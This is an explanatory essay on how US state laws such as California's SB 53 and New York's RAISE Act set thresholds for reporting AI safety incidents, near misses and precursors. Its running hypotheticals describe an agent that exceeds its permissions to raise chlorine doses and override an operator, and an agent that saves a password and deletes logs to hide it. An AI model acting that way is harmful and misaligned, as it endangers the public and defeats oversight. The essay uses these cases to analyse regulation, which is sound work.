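# Setting the reporting threshold for AI safety incidents: injury or death, near misses and precursors of catastrophe

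## What counts as an incident, a near miss and a precursor

AI incident reporting is the practice of notifying a public authority when an AI system has caused harm or come close to causing it. Three American states have passed laws requiring it of the companies that build the most capable models. California's SB 53 was the first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act also requires reporting of "serious incidents".

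Each of these laws sets a reporting threshold, the conditions an event must meet before the developer has a legal duty to report it. The main dispute is whether harm must already have occurred. Under a harm threshold, the developer reports only after a death, an injury or another listed harm. Under a risk threshold, the developer also reports events that show an increased risk of serious harm, even if no harm followed.

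### Who reports, and to whom

California's statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) share their main definitions almost word for word. Both define a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data, built for general output and adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or begun to. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework, but all frontier developers must report incidents.

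Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer's monitoring, which is why these laws cover theft of the weights.

In California, the reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. In New York, they go to an office inside the Department of Financial Services. In Illinois, they go to the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Members of the public may also file reports in California and New York, but only developers are required to. Both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. Cal OES will instead produce an anonymized, aggregated summary each year, starting on January 1, 2027.

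The laws put the duty on the developer because the developer usually knows first. It keeps the logs and often runs a model in-house before anyone else can use it. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine safety-critical industries, Wei and Heim (2025) point out that flaws that have not yet led to harm or a near miss come to light only through methods such as model evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Even when a customer finds the problem first, the complaint tends to go to a company. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency 10%. Most model developers are also the service providers for their own models.

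The exception is harm that nobody has yet connected with a model. A hospital may treat the injured for weeks before anyone suspects software. Even then, the developer's logs may be the best way to determine whether software caused the harm.

### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim divide the path to harm into four stages. To illustrate them, suppose a developer builds an agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer by itself) and plans to sell it to a town's water utility.

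In tests before release, the developer's staff find that the agent can break into the controllers that set chlorine levels in water plants. That ability is a hazard, meaning a set of conditions or capabilities that enables a system to cause harm. So far the agent is only on the developer's own servers, where it can't reach any water plant.

The utility then buys the agent to draw up maintenance schedules and connects it to the office network. The chlorine controllers are on the same network. Nothing has happened yet, but the hazard is now in an environment where it could do damage. Wei and Heim call this a hazardous situation.

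One night, while clearing a scheduling conflict, the agent logs in to a controller it has no permission to use and raises the chlorine dose tenfold. An operator resets the dose, and the agent raises it again. Forty minutes later, a technician cuts the agent's connection. The outflow pump happens to be shut for repair, so none of the water leaves the plant. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. According to Wei and Heim, harm is generally avoided in such cases because of circumstances beyond the system's control.

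Now run the same night again with the pump working. Forty people go to hospital, and the near miss has become a harm event.

The agent did the same thing on both nights. A harm threshold treats the nights differently because of the state of a pump, which has no bearing on how dangerous the agent is. This is the basic argument for reporting near misses. But a harm threshold has the advantage of relying on facts. No one disputes that there were forty patients, whereas "could have caused harm" is a judgment about something that didn't happen. Two careful engineers might disagree about whether the first night would still be a near miss if the plant also had an automatic shut-off that would have tripped within a minute.

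A precursor is an event or condition that forms one or more of the steps by which a catastrophe could come about. Suppose that months earlier the developer's engineers had used the same agent in-house, and that it had saved an administrator's password and deleted the log entry that showed this. "Near miss" describes this poorly, because nobody was anywhere near injury. But it is a precursor, because gaining access and hiding the traces are steps towards a model that its developer can no longer stop. An event can also be both, as the night with the broken pump was. If a chatbot gives one patient the wrong dose and a pharmacist catches the error, that is a near miss but probably not a precursor of any catastrophe.

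Sources define "incident" differently, which can mislead. Wei and Heim count near misses and harm events as incidents, and they call hazards and hazardous situations "issues". The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for potential dangers. It defines a "serious AI hazard", as quoted in techUK's *OECD incident report*, as an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" a serious incident or disaster. The night with the broken pump is therefore an incident for Wei and Heim but a hazard for the OECD. Wei and Heim's usage fits the American statutes better, since California's list of reportable incidents includes one kind that requires no harm.

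### Loss of control and catastrophic risk

Two further terms recur in the statutes, and the water plant is a fair test of both.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use "loss of control" without defining it. A workable reading is that a model acts outside the limits its developer or user set and they cannot promptly stop it. The agent at the plant kept overriding an operator for forty minutes, which most people would call loss of control. If the operator's first reset had held, the developer could argue that the utility never lost control because a person corrected the agent's mistake.

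"Catastrophic risk" does have a definition, and a demanding one. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
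- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition requires both the scale and the conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as alternatives, which would make the term far broader than it is in the statute. Forty patients are too few to meet the scale requirement, although the agent did evade its user's control. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal activity, and from harm done in combination with other software where the model did not materially contribute.

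### Taking a threshold clause apart

A reporting threshold usually occupies only a few lines of a statute. Here is an invented one, in two sentences:

> A frontier developer shall report to the Office any loss of control of a frontier model, in public or internal use, that causes death or bodily injury. The developer shall report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that such an event has occurred.

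The reporting rule has six elements: the kind of event (loss of control), the outcome required (death or bodily injury), the causal link ("causes"), the setting (public or internal use), the developer's knowledge (facts that support a reasonable belief) and the deadline (72 hours after the developer learns those facts). As it stands, the rule requires the developer to report the night forty people went to hospital, but not the night with the broken pump.

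The first possible change is to the outcome in the clause. If it read "that materially increases the risk of death or bodily injury", the developer would have to report both nights. This change can add many events, since 82% of reported safety incidents in one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite harmed nobody. California's legislators made the opposite change. According to the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), they narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", as one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns.

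If a rule lists the kinds of event that must be reported, it excludes every other kind, whatever the outcome. If the rule listed "unauthorized access to model weights" instead of "loss of control", the developer would not have to report either night, whether or not patients were involved, because nobody accessed the weights. A drafter can also leave out the list. Wei and Heim describe systems that invite reports of any possible problem, and others that define incidents by outcome, system behavior or breach of procedure. They regard it as unsettled which approach suits AI.

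The wording of the causal link matters when something else has also gone wrong. Suppose the utility had switched off its chlorine alarm. If the test is "causes", the developer can argue that the utility caused the injuries, but that argument mostly fails if the test is "materially contributes to". The RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it had a stricter test for the harms it covered. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and those activities had to be a "substantial factor" in it. A strict link can also delay reporting, because the developer may need to finish an investigation before it can tell whether it has a duty to report.

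If the developer ran the agent in the cooling plant of its own data center and the agent injured a worker there, a rule without the words "or internal" would not require a report. Testing is harder to address because developers deliberately provoke bad behavior many times, and a regulator has little use for a report each time they succeed. An evaluation exclusion keeps this deliberately provoked behavior from counting. California and New York attach one to their clause on models that deceive their developers. Such exclusions are harder to apply when a test has effects outside the test environment. If the agent had reached the real plant from a simulated one, a broad exclusion could cover the whole episode, while one limited to the behavior the test was designed to elicit might not.

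When the duty to report begins depends on what the developer knows. Under the sample clause, it begins when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that such an event has occurred. If the clause instead said "after determining that such an event has occurred", the reporting period would not start until the developer finished its inquiry, which could take six weeks. New York's act contains both triggers, while California's uses the single word "discovering". None of these wordings helps much if the developer never learns of the event. The technician who cut the agent's connection knew about it that night, but the developer might learn of it from its logs, from a complaint, or not at all. California does put some pressure on large developers to look, by requiring them to publish how they identify critical safety incidents (both states' term for reportable ones).

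Extending the reporting deadline to California's 15 days affects whether officials can still act on an event and how much the developer can explain in the first report, but not which events are reportable. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and both let the developer amend its report later. Wei and Heim also suggest a quick first notice for severe incidents, with the findings to follow.

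### The laws and bills

New York appears twice below because the legislature changed its definition. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* summarizes the 2025 version as covering events suggesting that a model "could cause or has caused" critical harm. The amendment replaced that definition with California's four kinds of incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives the dates of both versions.

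The table's entry for Illinois is less certain because it rests on a secondary description. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state's definitions and thresholds as closely tracking those of the other two states. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* supplies the dates.

There appears to be no federal statute on AI incident reporting. Wei and Heim mention 2024 bills that would have set up or explored voluntary reporting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology. More recent federal proposals use lists of dangerous events and capabilities.

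| Law or bill | Date | Status | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Vetoed | Risk |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Adopted; duties phase in | Harm, including harm to rights |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | June 2025 | Signed December 19, 2025; since replaced | Risk |
| California SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Harm for three kinds of incident, risk for one |
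| New York RAISE Act, as amended | March 27, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 6, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | Probably close to SB 53 |

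## Deciding what the reports are for

Whether a threshold is too high or too low depends on what officials will do with the reports. California's legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces them, that timely reporting keeps authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and that transparency can advance accountability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added that reporting should let officials address potential harms before they become catastrophes, and should narrow the gap between regulators' knowledge and the industry's.

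The reports are for responding to emergencies, holding developers to account, learning how systems fail, and giving lawmakers evidence for later rules. The best threshold is not the same for all of these purposes.

Much of the thinking behind SB 53 comes from a group of experts whom Governor Newsom convened in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend "adverse event reporting", the medical name for incident reporting. They want reporting to be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. They expect regulators to learn of harms nobody listed in advance, companies to fix problems before they become expensive, and the two to coordinate better. They also expect the cost to be modest, since a company reports only when something happens. The first difficulty they name is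 deciding which events count. They want criteria broad enough to catch unforeseen risks, but advise starting with "a tightly defined set of harms" and revising the criteria as reports come in.

### Responding to an emergency

An emergency office needs to hear about danger that is still present. At the water plant, the best time to call was during the forty minutes when the agent kept raising the chlorine dose, before anyone knew whether the water would leave the plant. Officials need to know where the danger is, who could get hurt, whether anyone can stop the model and whom to call back. The caller doesn't need to explain why the agent raised the dose.

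Emergency response favors a narrow risk threshold, such as imminent danger to people, with a deadline in hours. Waiting for an injury would defeat the purpose, but requiring a report of every near miss within hours would be no better. Emergency responders can do nothing about a near miss that the developer finds in its logs three weeks later, when it has already cut off the agent's access.

California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger comes close to this, but it covers only critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm to have occurred already. As the statute is worded, an agent that is out of control in a water network but has hurt nobody doesn't trigger the rule unless it has also deceived its developer in the way the fourth kind describes. Many developers would report it anyway.

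When the rule does apply, the developer calls the police or another suitable authority. The committee reasoned that these authorities can act quickly in ways Cal OES may not. The developer must still report to Cal OES within 15 days, but by then the report is mostly useful for purposes other than responding to the emergency.

### Holding developers to account

A prosecutor or court usually starts from an injury and works backwards. They need the logs, a record of who knew what and when, and the developer's own safety rules to compare with its conduct. They can wait weeks for a full account, provided nobody deletes the logs. California requires only four things in an incident report, which are enough to open an inquiry but not to finish it: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

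A harm threshold suits this purpose fairly well, because an injury gives investigators a victim and an outcome to trace. But a company can break its own safety rules without hurting anyone, and SB 53 provides for penalties of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to follow its published framework, even if nobody was injured. Such breaches are hard to detect. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Incident reports could help, but under a harm threshold they would reveal a breach only after someone had been hurt.

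Accountability also depends on who can read the reports. In California, the public can't, and even the legislators and the governor may receive redacted versions, according to CalMatters (2025). Bommasani and colleagues think disclosure is much more likely to produce accountability when journalists, researchers and civil society can see it. A developer in California therefore answers mainly to officials. Those officials would learn more if the threshold were lower, but the public would see the same information about any one company as before.

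### Learning how systems fail

An engineer cannot learn from the forty patients why the agent overrode the operator, so the two nights at the plant are equally informative on that question. A third night on which an alarm stopped the agent would be more useful, because it would show which safeguard works. An office that collects only harm events would miss that night, since it hears only about cases in which every safeguard failed.

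A risk threshold is therefore better for learning. Reports meant for learning need far more detail than an emergency call: what the model had access to, what it did and in what order, which controls failed and what stopped it. A report that gets these details right after two months is more useful than a quick one that doesn't. The findings also have to reach other developers, whose models may share the weakness. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies could pass anonymized findings to those developers.

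Developers may hesitate to report their own mistakes candidly because prosecutors could use the reports against them. Other industries have faced this problem. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They expect better results where the reporter also wants the problem solved, or where the law offers some protection in return for reporting.

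The goals of learning and accountability conflict. Investigators who want to learn from incidents need many frank reports, which heavy penalties discourage. Prosecutors need those penalties and can manage with fewer reports. A single reporting duty, with one threshold and one set of consequences, will therefore serve one of these goals badly.

### Giving lawmakers evidence

Legislators need to know which kinds of failure happen, how often they happen and how severe they are, in categories that stay the same from year to year. An annual summary is fast enough for most of this, since legislators rarely need to hear about any one event quickly.

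Lawmakers face what *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, calls an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that they may entrench policies that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed to serious risks if they delay. The report presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma by generating evidence for later policy. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes disclosure as a way to create the "information infrastructure" that future policy will need.

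A harm threshold gives lawmakers solid evidence, but only after the harm they hoped to prevent has happened. If the first annual summary from Cal OES lists no incidents, they won't be able to tell whether the models were safe or harm was avoided by luck. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point out that in the year after SB 53 passed, models exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases. Such events can easily fall outside California's definition if nobody is injured.

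Near-miss counts can mislead in other ways. As *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains, raw incident counts can't show whether a system is more harmful or just more widely used, so exposure and harm need separate estimates. A developer that improves its monitoring will also find more near misses, and a legislator could mistake that for growing danger. That would push lawmakers towards the premature rules described in the first half of the dilemma. So this purpose favors a risk threshold, but only if reports include usage figures and use categories that leave little to each developer's judgment.

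### The case for waiting for harm

A developer's lawyer would probably want a clear reporting threshold. She has days to decide whether an event counts, and failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million. She would prefer a threshold based on how many people were hurt to one that depends on what might have happened.

In a joint letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked for a "brightline threshold" in the whistleblower provisions, because researchers can disagree about what constitutes a risk. They also objected that a developer may not have all the facts for an incident report within 15 days. Both complaints are stronger for near misses, because the developer must also work out what would have happened.

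This argument is strongest when reports are used for accountability, because a penalty follows. But it is really an argument against vague wording. "The model logged in to a system it had no permission to use" is as easy to check as an injury, and a harm threshold still leaves room for dispute about what caused the injury.

Reporting also costs money, much of it spent by the office that receives the reports. Bommasani and colleagues warn that overly inclusive criteria in other fields have sometimes risked "drowning signal in noise". They cite an estimate that running a mandatory cyber-incident reporting system and reviewing the reports will cost the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, billions of dollars over ten years, although they think the benefits probably far exceed this. That system covers many more organizations than the few that train frontier models, so the figure is a poor guide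 to what Cal OES would spend.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts "near harms" as well as harms, is a closer warning. According to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), two years after its launch it had a backlog of submissions that didn't meet even those criteria. But the database takes submissions from the public, and SB 53 lets Cal OES leave public reports unread. Cal OES must review every report from a developer, so a broad threshold would add directly to its work. Trivial reports are most damaging in an emergency, when an urgent report can sit behind fifty of them, and less so when an analyst is looking for patterns and can take a sample.

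A wider duty could also discourage developers from looking for problems if every near miss they find brings paperwork and legal exposure. This is a serious objection to a risk threshold for learning, which depends on those reports. One answer is to require monitoring too. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Developers would watch for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The request, as Engadget quotes it, did not include reporting.

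Collecting reports also creates a security risk. A near-miss report may describe a method of breaking into a system that still works, and an office that holds hundreds of such reports becomes an attractive target. In their letter, the trade groups raised a similar concern about another part of SB 53, fearing that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. But an injury report can reveal the same weakness, so a harm threshold reduces the danger only by reducing the number of reports. The danger depends on how much technical detail the reports contain and how well the office protects them. It is greatest for reports meant for learning, which often have to describe the method, while an emergency call can leave it out.

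The broadest objection is that government should deal with harms that have occurred. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, raised it against SB 53 as a whole, complaining in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* that developers would have to prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". The association's *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024) similarly favored regulation that "addresses specific harms" and accused that bill of forcing developers into "speculative fiction".

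This argument has some force against telling developers how to build their models, because a mistaken rule can block useful work for years. It has less force against reporting, because if lawmakers should wait for evidence before they regulate, they need a way to get it. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room to build rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". A near miss is a demonstrated risk, since the agent did override the operator, whatever happened to the water afterwards.

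The advice to start narrow is perhaps the best argument for a harm threshold today, because a new office can learn to handle ten reports before it has to handle a thousand. But Bommasani and colleagues paired that advice with regular review, and suggested giving agencies authority to expand the criteria. SB 53 provides for yearly recommendations on who counts as a frontier developer, but not on what counts as an incident. Reviewing the reports won't fully make up for this, because an office that receives only reports of harm can't tell from them what its criteria leave out.

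### The case for near misses

An office can learn about the causes of catastrophes by studying near misses, if the two have the same causes. Near misses should be more common and do far less harm. The usual method of studying the accidents themselves works badly for catastrophes, because too many would have to happen before a pattern emerged.

Bommasani and colleagues, writing about evidence in general, point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. Assessors of AI governance have also begun to look for near-miss coverage. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has a separate criterion for whether incident reporting explicitly covers near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks. The criterion shows that these assessors value such coverage, but it isn't evidence that the coverage prevents accidents.

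The argument depends on near misses and catastrophes sharing causes. At the water plant they plainly do, but a pharmacist catching a chatbot's dosing error gives very little evidence of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. A thousand such reports could even mislead officials about where the danger lies. So the argument supports reporting precursors and near misses that could plausibly lead to something much worse, but not everything that nearly went wrong.

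Near-miss reporting is most useful for learning, provided the reports include what stopped the event. Without that detail, a near miss could be evidence of either a weak system or a strong safeguard. Near-miss reports are also good evidence for lawmakers, subject to the cautions about counts above. They help with emergencies only when the danger is still present. They do little for accountability, and heavy penalties for the near misses themselves would discourage the reports that make learning possible.

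Even ample warning doesn't guarantee a response. Bommasani and colleagues recount how in 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It spread to between 5% and 10% of them within a day, and he couldn't stop it. Researchers had already identified the underlying weaknesses, and newspapers covered the episode widely. The courts convicted Morris, but many of the weaknesses remained. Officials had the information a near-miss report would have given them, but nobody had the job of acting on it.

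## Requiring injury or death: California

Most of the incidents that California requires developers to report involve a death or an injury. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Developers have to report an event if it fits any of the four, but not otherwise, even if they find it alarming.

### The four kinds of incident

A developer must report unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (copying them out of the developer's systems), if death or bodily injury results. Suppose a contractor copies the weights in March and sells them to a buyer who trains away the model's safeguards. In November an extortionist uses the altered copy to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Even if the developer has known about the theft since March, this clause doesn't require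 a report until the developer learns of the death and connects it with the stolen copy, which may never happen.

Loss of control of a frontier model is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. The injury doesn't have to be serious, and one worker's bruised hand is apparently enough. The Legislature wrote "serious injury" into the definition of catastrophic risk and "serious physical injury" into the 24-hour rule, but only "bodily injury" here and in the weights clause.

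A developer must also report "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk includes property damage above $1 billion, and this is the only clause under which a loss of property can be reportable when nobody is hurt. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as a loss of property.

The remaining clause covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

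The penalty for failing to report applies only to large frontier developers, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

### What changed after July

The bill had a lower threshold for much of the summer of 2025. The table compares the signed law with the July 8 version, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection restated it that month.

| Element | July 8, 2025 | As signed, September 29, 2025 |
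|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Any unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophic harm | Harm from a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same wording, but more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Loss of control | Causing death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Causing death or bodily injury |
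| Deception of the developer | Any that subverts controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it | Only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Models covered | Every foundation model of a developer that has trained one with more than 10^26 operations | Only models trained with more than 10^26 operations |

Officials lose the most warning from the change to the weights clause. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that a stolen model probably still has some safeguards, but that someone with full control of it can train them away. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, told the same outlet that exfiltration should be a "huge, huge red flag" because it leads to the injuries. On her account, the law requires developers to report exfiltration only after it has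 led to injury.

The July clause was too broad because it covered any unauthorized access. An engineer who opened a file of weights with an expired permission would have triggered a report. Legislators could have excluded such trivial cases by limiting the clause to outsiders, or to weights that leave the developer's control. They instead required an injury, which also excluded most thefts.

The law's whistleblower chapter has its own clause on model weights, under which property damage or loss is enough to make an event a "critical safety incident". But that chapter uses the term only to identify which employees it protects, so the wider wording creates no duty to report. The difference may be a drafting error.

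Dropping property damage from the loss-of-control clause had the less obvious effect of excluding many near misses, which the July text would have covered without using the term. An agent that escapes its limits will often do some cheap damage, such as deleting files or running up a bill. On the night the pump was shut at the water plant, nobody was hurt, but the utility would have had to drain a tank of overdosed water. Under the July text, the developer could well have had to report that night because of the spoiled water. The property wording had no minimum amount, so it would also have covered a $10 loss. A minimum of, say, $100,000 would have fixed that.

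The Legislature broadened the definition of catastrophic risk by halving the number of casualties required, but narrowed it by limiting the conduct that counts. The July text covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, and it included cyberattacks that a model merely assisted. Under the signed text, the harm must come from a single incident and, in a cyberattack, the model must act without meaningful human oversight. If a gang used a model to help write an attack that did $3 billion in damage, and gang members directed the work throughout, the July definition would have covered the attack, but the signed one probably wouldn't.

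The signed law omits an early-warning duty that the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to add in July. Developers would have had to tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed certain of their own capability thresholds. In Wei and Heim's terms, this would have been a report of a hazard, made before any incident. The law instead requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, which doesn't cover models they use only in-house.

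### Who asked for the changes

In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen ways the bill had become narrower, including the new limits on incidents. It said all thirteen changes were made "to address opposition concerns" and did not link any of them to a particular opponent.

The best-documented opponents are the California Chamber of Commerce and the two trade groups that signed its joint letter. In the passages the committee reproduced, they asked for a more flexible deadline and 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, but not for an injury requirement. However, they wrote after the September 5 amendments, when the requirement was already in the bill, so its absence from their requests is weak evidence about what they had wanted earlier.

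Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had provided technical assistance and Wiener had held talks with TechNet, one of the trade groups behind the joint letter. When reporters asked who was involved in individual edits, Wiener could not recall many of the details, and his staff said they were "unable to answer these questions".

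The outlet then requested the legislative records. The San Francisco Public Press later reported that the Senate Rules Committee released letters that companies and organizations had sent to other committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. The committee cited an exemption that allows it to withhold them but does not require it to. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another co-sponsor, did describe pressure from AI companies, but over the whistleblower protections. Companies had access to Wiener's office while the bill was changing, and the committee attributed the changes to opposition, but the public records these reporters obtained don't show who proposed the words "death or bodily injury."

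The history of the lower casualty figure is better documented. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, asked Wiener at a hearing where the figure of 100 came from and said it seemed like a lot. Mebust recalled that "we had to pick a number."

The cost estimates don't explain the narrowing either. When the Attorney General was to receive the reports, the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff, according to the Senate's floor analysis. After the amendments, the estimate for Cal OES was possibly "in the low millions of dollars annually", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Department of Justice figure includes investigations and enforcement, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign in them that legislators expected the injury requirement to save much money.

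Some supporters had considered the wider version narrow enough. The Senate's floor analysis quotes a letter in which the Secure AI Project and its allies praised the bill's "tightly defined set of critical safety incidents". The letter describes the bill as it stood before September 5. That version made a theft of weights reportable whether or not anyone was hurt.

### Deception needs no victim

The deception clause is the part of SB 53 that works as a risk threshold. In the earlier example, an in-house agent saved a password and deleted the log entry. The deletion was a deceptive technique that subverted the developer's monitoring during ordinary work. The developer must report it only if the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

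That is difficult for the developer to judge, because a catastrophic risk is already a probability and the statute gives no baseline for deciding whether it has risen. If the model had the same tendency on the day it was trained, the developer could argue that the deletion revealed an existing risk without increasing it. A regulator could answer that the word "demonstrates" makes the event count as evidence, and that a risk nobody knew about is greater than one the developer is guarding against. The developer could also point out that the password opened only a file server, from which the agent couldn't have hurt fifty people. If the developer accepts its own argument, it sends no report, and Cal OES has nothing to review.

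The clause covers only deception of the developer. It leaves out a model that deceives only a customer, as well as the agent at the water plant, which overrode the utility's operator openly. It also excludes behavior during evaluations, but only in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". On a plain reading, that exclusion doesn't apply if a model unexpectedly hides its actions during a test of its programming skill.

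This clause is easy to confuse with the others. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a careful plain-language account of the signed text, correctly applies the injury requirement to both the weights and loss-of-control clauses in its long summary. Its short summary omits the requirement from the weights clause, so someone who read only that summary would think theft of weights was reportable even if it injured no one.

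### The 24-hour duty

Imminent danger shortens the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, but it doesn't make any other event reportable. In practice, the 24-hour rule applies mainly when somebody is already hurt and others may soon be. If the first patient from the poisoned town reaches hospital while the agent is still raising the chlorine dose, the developer has 24 hours from discovering the danger to report the incident.

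The drafting history suggests that legislators intended broader reporting. In July the committee compared the bill's 15-day reporting deadline with the 72-hour deadline in New York's bill, and asked whether the Attorney General was the right official to respond to an imminent threat. Wiener agreed to add an urgent report to law enforcement. The committee gave the example of a developer that detects that its model "helped develop a bioweapon".

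But if nobody has released the weapon, this example doesn't clearly fit any of the four kinds. Nobody has taken the model's weights, the model is under control and it hasn't deceived its developer. Only the clause on catastrophic harm might apply, and no harm has occurred yet. The July text had the same problem, so the later amendments didn't cause it. A responsible developer would call the police at once, and other laws may require it to, but SB 53 does not appear to.

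### How much harm is enough

The phrase "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" has at least two plausible readings. Under the narrow reading, a risk of more than 50 casualties materializes only when there are more than 50 casualties. Under the broad reading, it materializes when the dangerous conduct happens and does some harm, even if casualties don't exceed 50.

Suppose a man with no training in chemistry uses expert-level help from a frontier model to make a nerve agent, then releases it in a station. A ventilation fault disperses most of it, but ten people die. The man stole no weights, and the model stayed under its developer's control and deceived nobody. Unless the clause on catastrophic harm covers these ten deaths, the developer doesn't have to report them. The same goes for an autonomous cyberattack that destroys $900 million of property without injuring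 anyone.

The definition's structure gives some support to the narrow reading. The Legislature defined a catastrophic risk by its outcome, so "materialization" naturally means that the outcome has occurred. Also, if any harm were enough, the separate clause on loss of control would be partly redundant, because evading the control of a developer or user is already one of the three kinds of catastrophic conduct.

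The clause's wording supports the broad reading, because it requires only "harm" and sets no number, though the drafters could have set one. The act also directs courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, which include keeping authorities informed of emerging risks. A rule that left out ten deaths from a chemical weapon would serve that purpose badly. The broad reading therefore seems slightly stronger, but a developer that relied on the narrow one would have a respectable defense. The act expressly authorizes Cal OES to write regulations only to recognize equivalent federal rules, so the office may be unable to settle the question with a binding definition, though it could still publish guidance.

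### Other ways for the state to find out

The state may still learn of a near miss that isn't a critical safety incident. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish these assessments. Under the signed law they are confidential, and Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know.

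These summaries could mention the agent that deleted its log entry. But because they summarize assessments, they include an event only if the developer thought it relevant, and it may appear months later. They also cover only internal use, so the developer has no similar way to report what happened on the night with the broken pump, when a customer was using the agent.

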